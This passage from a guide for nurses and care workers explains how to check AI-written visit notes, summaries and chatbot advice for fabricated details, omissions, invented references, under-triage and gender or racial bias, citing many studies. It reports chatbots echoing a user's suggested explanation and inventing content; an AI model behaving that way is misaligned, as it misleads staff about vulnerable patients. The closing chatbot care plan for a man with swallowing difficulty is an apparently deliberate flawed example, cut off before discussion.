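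Amina can find this error by asking who said or did what each sentence describes. Doris told her about the porridge, the knee and the wedding, and Amina did the washing and dressing herself, but nobody checked the skin. Checking five sentences this way takes less than a minute.

The note also leaves out the coughing, which can be a sign of trouble swallowing. Amina won't discover this by checking each sentence, because none of them mentions the coughing. She has to start from the visit instead. If she asks herself, before opening the note, what the next care worker most needs to know, she will probably think of the coughing and can then look for it in the note.

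This second check depends on her memory, which gets less reliable with every visit on her round. If she reads the note at the end of the day, she may have to go back to the transcript. The consultations Nolan and Burke recorded averaged 14 minutes, and reading a 2,226-word transcript takes about nine minutes at an ordinary speed. Even then, the software may have dropped the words she is looking for. Jotting down "coughing, tea" during the visit is safer.

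A manager who reads the note the next day could discover the fabrication by asking Amina about it or looking at Doris's heels, but would have no reason to ask about coughing.

### Summaries and care plans

A nurse often can't check a discharge summary against her memory of a single conversation, because the software drafted it from days or weeks of entries by many people. She can't reread them all, but she can check that the summary includes what changed during the stay, such as medicines that doctors started or stopped, and any tasks that remain, such as chasing a blood result. Omissions of this kind are the hardest for the next team to notice, because they may have only the summary.

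A handover summary is easier to check in one respect, because the nurse who looked after the patient is still there and can name her main worry about him before she reads the draft. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, AI-written handover notes scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.90 and 4.50 for physicians' notes. The AI notes were decent on average, but 8% of their completeness ratings were as low as 2, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes.

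If a care worker types four facts about a resident into a chatbot and gets back a two-page care plan, most of the plan must come from what is typical of care plans. The care worker can underline every detail that is specific to the resident and check it against what he typed. Any detail he didn't supply, such as "prefers a shower in the morning", is a guess. To find out what the plan lacks, he needs to talk to the resident and to the colleagues who know her.

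### What to check first

Nobody seems to have tested which order is best for checking AI-written text, but it makes sense to start with the errors that could do the most harm. The examples below come from Taylor and colleagues and from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*.

| Check | Compare it with | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Wristband or care record | Wrong date of birth |
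| 2. Allergies | Allergy record, and the person | Allergy to prawns entered as no known allergies |
| 3. Medicines | Medication chart | Spouse's anxiety medicine in the patient's note |
| 4. Doses and units | Prescription | 160 mg instead of 145 mg |
| 5. Risks | What staff saw or heard | No mention of weight loss and fatigue |
| 6. Instructions | The decision that somebody actually made | Blood test "in 1 week" instead of one week before the follow-up |
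| 7. Wording | The reader's own sense | Irrelevant remark about using a computer |

Checking identity comes first because nothing else in a note can be trusted if it is about the wrong person. Of the 46 errors that the scribe with video made, nine were in an identity detail, the date of birth.

The first four checks are quick because staff can compare the text with something already on record. The fifth takes more thought, as Amina's visit shows, and staff will be tempted to skip it. Wording is the last check. Readers notice it before anything else, so a nurse who has just tidied a few clumsy sentences may feel that she has checked the note without having looked at any of the doses.

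Care workers who can't open the prescription or the allergy record can still check the AI's text against what they saw and did themselves, and ask a senior colleague to confirm the medicines.

### Checks that do not count

Staff can't check an answer by asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. It generates its reply the same way it generated the answer, which is now part of the text it continues. It may confirm a wrong dose, or apologise for a right one because the question implied doubt. Getting the same answer twice is also weak evidence that it is right, since a model can repeat a mistake.

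Agreement between two documents is weak evidence that they are correct if software wrote one from the other. If a discharge summary and a visit note both list diabetes, the summary may have copied a mistake from the note. A colleague who reads only the AI's note and finds it sensible hasn't checked it against another source.

Staff can ask the software where in the transcript or record a statement comes from. This is useful only if someone then opens that passage and reads it, because the passage is the evidence for the statement.

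### Invented references

Chatbots can also cite papers that don't exist. In *The Illusion of Evidence*, Cho warns nurses that these references often include a familiar journal, plausible authors and even a DOI, the code that identifies an article online. The journal issue may be real but not contain the article.

In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. These rates are old, and chatbots that search the web probably produce fewer fake references, but the problem may not have gone away. Cho reports that journal editors are seeing more fake references in submitted manuscripts.

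A nurse can check a reference by searching for its title in PubMed, a free database of medical research, and comparing the authors, journal and year. If the paper exists, the nurse still has to open it and find the claim because, as Cho points out, some references lead to real articles that don't support the statement. For example, a study of healthy adults may not justify advice about frail residents. When a chatbot cites a guideline, it is safer to find the guideline on the issuing organisation's website than to follow the chatbot's summary.

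### Chatbot answers about urgency

The most dangerous chatbot error in daily care may be false reassurance about someone who needs urgent help. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a service for the public rather than a nursing tool, but care workers do type residents' symptoms into chatbots.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. They submitted each version 16 times, for a total of 960 answers, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent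 each case was. Half of the cases had one correct level of urgency, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that were both acceptable.

| Right advice (cases with one right level) | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency answers, ChatGPT Health wrongly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 answers came from two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, all 128 answers were right. The error rate of about half therefore applies only to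 the two emergencies that were still developing, which are also the kind a care worker is most likely to be unsure and ask about.

Staff can use the explanations to catch this kind of error. Some of the asthma answers mentioned the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. A nurse who reads the listed facts separately from the conclusion may see that the two conflict.

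Adding test results raised accuracy from 55% to 78% overall, but it didn't help in the emergencies. For ketoacidosis, 5 of 16 answers understated the urgency when the researchers included test results, and none did when they gave only the symptoms. In a scenario about a patient who had thought of taking an overdose, all 16 answers without test results showed a crisis-line banner, but none of the 16 with normal results did. Normal blood tests have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal. These are single scenarios, but they suggest that reassuring details can make an answer worse.

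An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service and that the company updates the model continuously. The first objection is partly fair, because the researchers made the chatbot pick one level of urgency and didn't let it ask questions, as it could in a real conversation. But real users also leave things out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial with 1,298 members of the public. Three older language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenario. People who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any other source they chose.

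Newer models still make such mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. Among 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The scenarios differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the figures don't show how much the software has improved. Even the lowest error rate, 4 in 50, is too high to justify delaying care because a model says there is "no need to worry".

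Chatbots are better at general knowledge than at assessing individual patients. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, gave five chatbots questions for a Chinese nursing examination, and all passed, with 77% to 93% correct. The chatbots were more limited in complex cases that required individual assessment. Two experienced cancer nurses gave the same mark for correctness, on a four-point scale, to only 62% of these answers. Specialists can therefore disagree about an answer even when they have time to think about it, and a care worker shouldn't have to settle it alone.

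### Answers that follow the user's suggestion

A chatbot's answer may also favour what the user seems to believe. If a care worker types "she's just tired after the party, isn't she?", the chatbot may simply restate that explanation in better prose.

The ChatGPT Health study comes close to testing this, because some messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when the message included such a remark and in 3.3% when it did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which sounds larger than a difference of ten percentage points.

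The effect of a relative's reassuring remark was also less one-sided than the abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* implies. The paper says most shifts were towards less urgent care, but that majority was 21 out of 40, and 8 of the 40 occurred without any remark. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that physicians considered acceptable. In the more serious cases with one right answer, the remark had no significant effect. According to the paper's supplement, advice in those cases was not urgent enough in 13.4% of answers with the remark and 17.9% without it. A relative's reassurance thus seems to matter mainly when more than one level of urgency is acceptable.

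The study may understate the problem, because each test used a single message and the reassurance came from somebody other than the user. In a longer exchange, a care worker can keep pressing until the chatbot changes its answer. Ma and colleagues found that only one of 42 nursing studies used a model designed for extended conversation, so there is very little evidence about longer exchanges.

A chatbot may agree with whatever explanation staff suggest. Staff can reduce this risk by describing what they observed without interpreting it. "She is 84, has slept since noon and is hard to wake" is a better prompt than asking whether she is tired from a party. They can also start a new chat and suggest the opposite explanation. If the chatbot agrees with both explanations, its answer depends on the wording and is not evidence about the resident. Advice that stays the same could still be wrong.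 Somebody who is hard to wake needs urgent help, whatever the chatbot's answer.

### The time that checking takes

Nurses report that AI-written answers save time on some tasks but add time to others. For *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a hospital for blood diseases in Tianjin, China. Patients there asked a chatbot questions, and nurses read the conversations afterwards. One nurse said that patients no longer kept stopping her to ask the same things, which left her more time for other work.

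The same group of nurses also had to help patients phrase their questions, correct answers that didn't fit the patient's situation and add missing information. One worried that if nurses forgot to check the answers, patients would be left with wrong information. Another found that patients who used the chatbot tended to ask more questions afterwards, and a junior colleague could hardly keep up.

These interviews don't show whether checking uses up the time the chatbot saves, because nobody measured either. The nurses belonged to the team that had introduced the chatbot in a trial, so they may have judged it more favourably. The chatbot also ran on a small language model, and a more capable one might need fewer corrections.

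Whether an AI scribe still saves time once its notes are checked probably depends on how thorough the check is. Suppose it saves a nurse five minutes of typing per visit. If she spends one minute checking identity, allergies, medicines and doses and recalling what mattered most, she still saves four minutes. If she reads a nine-minute transcript from beginning to end, it would have been quicker to write the note herself. If her employer adds visits to her round to fill the full five minutes, she has no time for any check.

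Staff vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In the UC Davis pilot, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words in their drafts on average, and they left 14.9% of the notes for which data were available unedited. They may have read those notes and found nothing to correct, since two thirds of the notes that physicians assessed had no errors. A manager therefore can't tell from the editing figures which physicians read a note before signing it.

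Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*. The nurses saw documentation as a relatively low-risk use of AI, but still wanted a person to review the text. Calling this low-risk is reasonable for a note about a grandson's wedding, but the same note may also contain an allergy or a dose.

Nolan and Burke suggest reversing the roles, so that the clinician writes the note and the software reviews it. This gives up much of the time saved on typing. But the clinician then starts from memory, which is the best protection against omissions, and can ignore the software's bad suggestions without having to hunt for them in a finished note.

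## How can staff recognise a biased output?

A biased output contains an error or a choice of wording that systematically disadvantages one group of people. The scribe at UC Davis that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's made a single mistake that could have affected any patient. If a scribe made that mistake twice as often with patients who have a strong accent, it would be biased against them, even though each faulty note would look like the one at UC Davis.

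Bias usually shows only across many outputs, so a nurse can rarely prove it by checking a single document, as she can prove that a dose is wrong by checking the prescription. The systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* notes that people who use biased algorithms are often unaware of the bias.

### How bias gets into an output

Some groups hardly appear in the data that developers use. For decades, researchers excluded pregnant women and women of child-bearing age from clinical studies, as *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so software has less data about them to learn from. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with 15 heart conditions, and for 14 of them it produced too many men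 compared with US figures. Models that write visit notes can have the same bias. In *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations*, they mostly described the patient as a man when the conversation didn't reveal the patient's gender.

Software can also predict the wrong thing. Records don't contain "need for care", so developers have to choose a recorded substitute. A falls tool, for example, learns from recorded falls. If a woman who lives alone falls and gets herself up again, her fall isn't recorded, so the tool may underestimate the risk for people like her.

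Language models also learn bias from the prejudices in what people have written. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. GPT-4 made the patient Black 97% of the time. The disease is more common among Black Americans, but they make up far less than 97% of patients.

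### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known example of a poor stand-in comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. It compared the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with the patients' actual health. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

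At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

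The software did not use race. It predicted the next year's health care costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, and the software counted low spending as low need. Anyone who tested only its cost predictions would have found little wrong with it.

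The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Doctors did little to correct the scores, although they also saw information from the patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. Even if they can't recalculate a score, nurses can ask what it predicts. If the answer is cost, past admissions or use of services, they have reason to doubt a low score for someone who has struggled to get care.

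### Summaries of social care records

The most relevant study for care workers is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), from the London School of Economics. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs, which social workers had written as part of care assessments, from the records of one London borough. He used a language model to make a second version of each that changed only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and discarded pairs that no longer matched sentence by sentence. He also left out records that mentioned, for example, a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not give a comparable situation.

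Four language models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. BART and T5 came out in 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma in 2024.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table shows how many times certain words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
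|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

In one pair of outputs, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. It described a woman with the same record as "independent" despite her limitations and able to maintain her personal care. In another pair, the man's output listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

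Rickman chose these pairs to illustrate the differences, and most pairs would have been less striking. Overall, men's summaries contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. These modest gaps could matter when a council decides who gets help first. Rickman did not test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the two versions.

He checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for men or left them out for women. He found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks across all four models, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems. The women's summaries also scored as more positive in tone, so a reader looking for hostile language would have missed this bias, which could lead to women receiving less care.

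Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* opens its report on Rickman's study by claiming that over half of England's councils use AI tools that may play down women's needs. Rickman tested four language models rather than the products councils use. In a statement from LSE, he said his research highlights issues with one model and that all AI systems need rigorous testing.

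### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Rickman's test with newer models. His own rerun, on about 400 invented notes, used the same 2024 models and gave similar results. Related studies give conflicting results on whether the problem has gone away.

The most reassuring study is Young and Matthews (2026), *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They gave 17 models, including a later version of Gemma, descriptions of patients in pain and varied only race and sex. Some prompts stated these outright and others only implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Their findings are less certain for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One set-up gave the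 same White man the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

Young and Matthews did not analyse wording, but a model can give a man and a woman the same pain score and still describe them differently in a summary. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined how openly available models summarise people's life stories. The summaries tended to emphasise work for Black women and leisure for white women, and larger models were not necessarily better. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that ChatGPT-4o's recommendations still shifted when researchers changed the demographic labels in real case reports.

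A council or care home therefore can't assume that a newer model is fair, or that it shares Gemma's faults. It needs a test of the product it uses, on the kind of text its staff write.

### Signs in a single output

A worker can spot some warning signs by reading a single text. Loaded wording is the easiest to notice. In one of Rickman's pairs of summaries, T5 described a man as reluctant to accept cream for a rash, while the woman "refuses care" and is "verbally and physically abusive". In another, BART added a sentence about a woman's "unwise decisions" that did not appear in the man's summary. A care worker can replace a judgement with what happened, for instance "pushed the cream away twice this morning", so that the next colleague to visit knows what to expect without being told that she is difficult.

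Wording that plays down a person's needs is easier to miss because it sounds pleasant. A reader who sees "Manages well despite her limitations" should ask what the limitations are and who helps with them. If a summary mentions "health issues" without naming any, the record probably names them, and the worker can add them to the summary.

A text may also contain assumptions about someone's family or abilities. A care plan might assign the shopping to a daughter when nobody has asked her, or include large-print leaflets for a man of 85 who reads the newspaper without glasses. If such a detail came from neither the record nor the person, it is probably a guess based on age.

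With devices and image software, staff can recognise possible bias by considering the characteristics of the person being assessed, rather than the text. Skin tone can distort a reading, as it does with pulse oximeters, and body shape may do so too. Redness, an early sign of a pressure ulcer, is harder to see on dark skin, both in person and in a photograph. If an app finds nothing wrong with a dark-skinned resident's heel, the nurse should still feel whether it is warmer or firmer than the skin around it.

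Even experienced staff can miss bias when each text is reasonable by itself. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans for the same incident, in which a nurse failed to find a heart patient's vein and the patient became upset and insulted the nurse. Only the patient's age, sex, income, education and home area varied. Plans for older patients were about 1.6 times as likely to recommend family support. They were also 22% less likely to suggest training for the nurse or a review of the incident, although the patient's age seems irrelevant to whether the nurse should learn from a failed attempt.

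Two senior cardiac nurses rated 500 of these plans for safety, completeness and practical use, and gave them an average of 4.47 out of 5. Individual plans contained little to object to. The researchers could see the pattern only because they had 100 plans for each of 96 patient profiles. Some of the differences may be sensible tailoring, since an older patient may well need more help from family. The study covers one incident and one fairly old model, so it can't show how common such patterns are.

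### The swap test

A worker who suspects that an output would have been different for someone else can try a swap test. She writes a short description of an invented person, say Mrs Jones, who is 82, has arthritis and has fallen twice, and asks the tool for a care plan. Then she changes "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he", keeps everything else the same, and asks again. She can do the same with age or ethnicity, but should change one detail at a time so that she knows what caused any difference.

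Researchers use the same method. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, history, medicines and allergies the same. It excluded pregnancy and other conditions tied to one sex. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns and found that GPT-4.1's reasoning shifted in some cases.

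Staff must invent the person, because pasting a real resident's details into a chatbot may disclose them to an outside company. They should also use a tool their employer has approved, partly because a result from a different chatbot would reveal little about the one they use at work.

One pair of outputs cannot show whether a model is biased, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with identical wording each time. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs they compared. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Young and Matthews mention their earlier audit of five commercial models, in which swapping gender changed the answers in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Some of those answers would probably have changed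 without the swap.

Counting how often the two versions differ isn't much help either. Suppose a chatbot recommends a falls assessment in 50% of its plans for a man and 60% of its plans for an otherwise identical woman. If a nurse compares one plan for each, the plans will differ on the assessment 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). But two plans for the same man will also differ 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and two plans for the same woman 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a real gap between the patients raises the expected rate of disagreement above the average of these last two rates by only the square of the gap, so a gap of ten percentage points adds one point (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

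It is better to choose one feature in advance, such as whether the plan recommends a falls assessment, and count how often it appears in each version. With ten runs of each version, a result of nine against two would be worth reporting, but six against five would not be evidence of a difference. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 400 runs of each version, so the employer or the supplier should do that testing.

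A swap test that finds no difference can also falsely reassure staff. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The test can find bias that depends on the words in the prompt, but not bias that comes from what the software predicts. It is also impractical for a risk score calculated from a live record, because staff can't alter a patient's record for a test. When the test does find a difference, the difference isn't always unfair, and Rickman points out that output should sometimes differ by gender when gender is relevant to the person's care.

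### Why error rates need an audit

Suppose a falls tool misses 30% of falls in one group of patients and 15% in another. This is serious because patients in the first group who fall are twice as likely to have had no warning. A nurse who has looked after ten patients who fell in each group would expect to see about three misses in the first group and one or two in the second.

She couldn't conclude anything from that. If the tool missed 22.5% of falls in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of two or more misses about 40% of the time. With the true rates of 30% and 15%, the disadvantaged group would still have as many misses as the other group or fewer about 29% of the time, and she might decide that the tool was fair or even biased the other way. She would also have to look up what the tool had predicted before each fall and remember all the predictions.

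An audit of 400 patients who had fallen, 200 from each group, would find about 60 misses in one group and 30 in the other. If the tool were equally good for both groups, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits. A hospital group or a large care provider could collect those numbers if it records falls, scores and patients' characteristics in a form somebody can analyse.

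Whoever does the audit must decide what counts as fair. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes several measures. Equal opportunity requires the tool to catch the same share of real cases in every group. The falls tool fails this test because it catches 70% of falls in one group and 85% in the other. A stricter measure also requires the same rate of false alarms. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of people in each group, which would make little sense if one group really does fall more often. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed numerical method for routinely checking software already in use.

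An audit can also rely on a poor proxy, such as recorded falls in place of actual falls. If staff record falls less reliably for one group, an audit based on those records will miss the same falls as the tool.

### Staff have biases too

Human judgement, the alternative to a biased tool, also varies between groups of patients. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received pain relief. In another study they cite, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between races, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

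An AI output can reinforce such a belief. A nurse who tends to think that elderly women cope well will find nothing odd in a summary that describes one as independent despite her limitations. The summary may seem to confirm her view, but both may come from the same habits of writing about women. Software that learns from what nurses do can also pick up their biases. CONCERN, the early warning system that uses nurses' extra checks as a sign of worry, could give too low a score to patients whom nurses check less often than they should.

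An AI output can also correct a nurse's own belief. If software rates a patient's pain at 8 and the nurse had put it at 4, either rating could be biased. She can ask the patient again and consider whether she would have given the same rating to somebody of a different age, sex or ethnicity. She can use the same quick check on her own notes.

### What to report

Staff don't need to prove bias before they report it. A care worker who finds a woman's needs missing from a summary should correct the summary straight away, then report the problem to the person the employer has named. The report is most useful if it includes a copy of the output, the name of the tool, what the record or the person showed, and the characteristic that the worker thinks may have affected the output. It is enough to write, "The summary left out Mrs Smith's two falls, and I've noticed this more with women."

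Staff reports are also useful when a device seems unreliable on dark skin, a swap test shows a large gap, or a system repeatedly misses falls among residents who speak little English. Any of these may be due to chance. Only someone who can compare the reports with the outputs for everyone else can find out, and without the reports they may have no reason to look.

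## What is different for care workers outside hospitals?

Care workers in care homes and private homes often know the person they look after better than any nurse or doctor does, but they have less to check an AI output against. A ward nurse who doubts a risk score can look at the blood results, examine the patient and ask a nearby doctor. A home care worker who doubts a chatbot's answer may have only the person in front of her, the notes from earlier visits and a phone.

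There appear to be no experiments on how often care workers catch AI errors. The available sources are mostly guidance, statements and discussions within the sector. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from working conditions rather than measured.

### How working conditions affect checking

In May 2024, care workers from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford and wrote the Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI*. They described whole days without a break, more tasks than they had time for, and unpaid training, especially on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. They also wrote that others often ignore their professional opinions. One meeting can't show how common these problems are, but each would make checking AI outputs harder. A worker who gets no break will probably have to leave her AI-written notes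 until the end of the round. If her manager often ignores her, she may not bother to mention an error she spots.

Many care workers outside hospitals also work alone. When Adam Hart refused to give fluids to the woman with failing kidneys, a doctor overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. A home care worker has no colleague nearby to overhear and step in. She can phone her office, but whoever answers can't see the person in her care and may not have the AI output on screen, so she has to describe both.

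In care homes, as in hospitals, sensors can reduce how often staff see people. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), official guidance for providers in England, describes acoustic systems that detect disturbances at night so that staff need to make fewer intrusive checks. But someone can become very ill without making a sound, and staff may take the silence as reassurance. A worker who knows that a resident always gets up at 2am has a reason to check on him when he doesn't.

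Care workers also have much less clinical training than nurses. In England, the apprenticeship for new adult care workers centres on a Level 2 certificate, according to NCFE's *Unlocking potential*, while registered nurses need a degree. A care worker can check whether a note correctly describes the breakfast she served, but she usually doesn't have the training to judge whether two medicines are safe together.

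Digital records help a care worker check AI outputs only if she can open the right ones. The Department of Health and Social Care reports in *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) that four in five care providers use digital social care records. A worker may be able to see the care plan and earlier visit notes on her phone, but not the hospital letter the plan is based on. If software summarised that letter wrongly, someone with access has to open the letter to find the error.

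Working in a second language makes it harder to judge wording. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025) lists help with written English as a use of AI. This help is valuable because a worker may observe a great deal but struggle to write it down. But a worker who uses a chatbot because its English is better than hers may not notice when it changes her meaning. For example, "She managed half her lunch" can become "She manages her lunch", and the next worker won't learn that the resident left half of it.

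She can reduce this risk by first writing the facts as short sentences in the language she knows best, then finding each one in the finished note. If she isn't sure a polished sentence still means what she wrote, her own plain sentence is safer.

### Unapproved chatbots

Some staff use a public chatbot because their employer supplies nothing. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a UK improvement charity, held in July and August 2026. Four were with technology suppliers and two with sector organisations, and 54 people from councils and other social care roles attended a larger meeting. Contributors broadly agreed that AI was already in use, partly through "shadow use", which falls outside an employer's formal arrangements. Lacey says the briefing isn't a formal study, and it gives no figure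 for how common shadow use is.

The care workers who met in Oxford told their peers not to enter identifiable or sensitive information into public chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is good advice, but the less a worker tells the chatbot about a resident, the more of its care plan she will have to correct. An approved tool connected to the care record would largely avoid this problem, though it could still copy mistakes from the record.

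Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. A worker who isn't supposed to use ChatGPT can hardly show her manager a paragraph and ask whether it looks right. If she pastes it into the record without saying where it came from, her colleagues will assume she observed everything in it. When somebody later finds a mistake, nobody can trace it to the chatbot.

The Careworkers' Charity statement tells workers to get written permission and terms for using the tool from their employer. This protects the worker, but someone on a zero-hours contract may hesitate to ask. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* describes similar advice for social workers, who assess people's needs and arrange care. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) warned them that using AI on a personal device without permission increases their liability.

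Contributors told Lacey that a ban might just lead staff to hide their use of AI. Some US operators of housing and care for older people have set rules instead, according to Senior Housing News' *Every Vendor Now Sells AI* (2026). Priority Life Care in Indiana allows staff to enter protected health information only into approved tools that neither keep the data nor use it to train outside models. It also trains staff in what they may enter. Distinctive Living in New Jersey restricts the use of unapproved tools for confidential information and requires staff to review AI-generated work. These accounts come from the companies' own executives and include no figures on whether staff follow the policies.

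An employer's approval doesn't prove that a tool is accurate, and neither does a good inspection result. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, states in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that it does not assess or approve specific technologies.

### What care workers know

A care worker who sees the same woman every day knows how she usually speaks, how long she takes over breakfast and which complaints are routine. If the woman says "Oh, I'm marvellous" sarcastically, an AI transcript may record her words correctly but miss the sarcasm that the worker hears. Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers told Community Care that AI misses tone of voice, humour and body language.

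Knowing the person can help a care worker judge the output of software that assesses pain. The Department of Health and Social Care describes a tool that analyses a person's face for muscle movements linked to pain. A caregiver then records the person's movements and sounds, and the software calculates a score. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so a man with the condition may be in pain without showing the expected facial movements. A worker who knows that he grips the arm of his chair when his hip hurts has better evidence than the facial analysis provides. But the score also depends on what she records, so it can't serve as an independent check on her if she misses the grip.

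This knowledge takes time to build. In *More familiar carers and less travel under new social care plans*, the Department of Health and Social Care argues that familiar carers notice changes sooner, but acknowledges that people at home may see different carers over several days. NCFE, which awards care qualifications, puts staff turnover in adult social care in England at about 28%, with around 111,000 vacancies. If every worker had a 28% chance of leaving each year, about half (0.72 × 0.72 = 52%) of the staff working in a home when a resident arrived would still be there two years later. In practice, recent recruits probably leave more often than long-serving staff, so some residents will keep a few carers who know them well.

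The workers who depend most on a written plan are often the least able to see that it is wrong. An agency worker on her first shift can't know that a resident described as "quiet" normally talks all morning. An experienced colleague who spots such an error needs to correct the plan itself, because she won't be there to explain it after her own shift ends.

Nobody seems to have tested how much this familiarity protects against AI errors. The experiments with wound photographs and written cases asked nurses and doctors to assess patients they didn't know. A better test for care workers would be to plant errors in draft notes about residents they know and residents they don't, then compare how many errors they find in each set. The researchers would have to keep those drafts out of the real records.

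### A care plan for a man who has trouble swallowing

Take an invented case. Leela works in a care home that supplies no AI tool, and English is her third language. Her manager has asked her to update the eating and drinking plan for George, who is 81 and had a stroke last year. She leaves out his name and asks a public chatbot for a care plan for a man who has difficulty swallowing after a stroke and likes toast and tea. The answer is a page of good English that includes these lines:

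> Offer a soft diet, such as scrambled eggs, ripe banana and toast with the crusts removed. Ensure he is sitting upright, and encourage sips of tea between mouthfuls.

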